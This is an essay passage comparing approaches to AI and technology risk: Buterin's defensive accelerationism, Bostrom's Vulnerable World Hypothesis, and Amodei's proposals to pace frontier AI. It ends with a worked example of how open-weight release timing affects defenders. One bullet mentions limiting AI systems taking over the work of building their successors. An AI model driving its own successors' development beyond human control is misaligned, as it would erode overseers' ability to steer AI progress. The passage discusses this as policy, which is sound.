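Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is probably the best-known advocate of defence. In a 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism: speeding up technologies that make protection easier, such as secure software, clean indoor air and tools for checking information. He prefers defences that do not need an authority to decide who is trustworthy, partly because he fears central control of AI would give a few people too much power.

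Yet Buterin does not think defence can replace every limit on AI. In a 2025 follow-up, he supported legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would consider giving governments a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to allow more time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a complement to controlling AI capabilities.

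The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for prevention in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. A few of the millions of people able to make one would have used it, and no city could have withstood the attack. Bostrom argued that if technology ever made mass destruction that easy, civilisation would probably survive only with policing that could stop almost every attempt, and perhaps with much stronger global governance. He did not claim that such a technology is certain to appear, and he acknowledged that the surveillance needed to prevent attacks could help a tyrant.

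An invention is that dangerous only if defences against it are weak, so the defensive progress Buterin wants could make Bostrom's measures unnecessary for some threats. Engineered pandemics are the hardest case for Buterin. If large trials showed that clean air could stop a highly contagious virus, his approach would look much stronger. Until then, Bostrom's argument for stopping attempts to cause one is more convincing, although DNA screening is a far milder form of prevention than mass surveillance.

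Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that capabilities should advance more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
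- outside evaluators working inside AI companies
- a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of building their successors
- a slower pace for the most advanced models

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and expects AI to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious uses of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also has a commercial interest in industry-wide rules because they would bind Anthropic's competitors, though they would slow Anthropic too.

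Whether a slower frontier helps defenders depends on what open-weight developers do. Suppose their models are six months behind, and the leading companies delay a dangerous capability by two months. If the open-weight developers are delayed equally, attackers get the capability two months later, and defenders have two more months for the kinds of hardening that are slow. If the open-weight developers don't slow down, attackers get it on the original date, and defenders with early access to the closed model have four months to prepare instead of six. Amodei's September plan also called for coordination with China, where the best open-weight models come from. Without that coordination, slowing the American companies could shorten the head start that defenders had in 2026.
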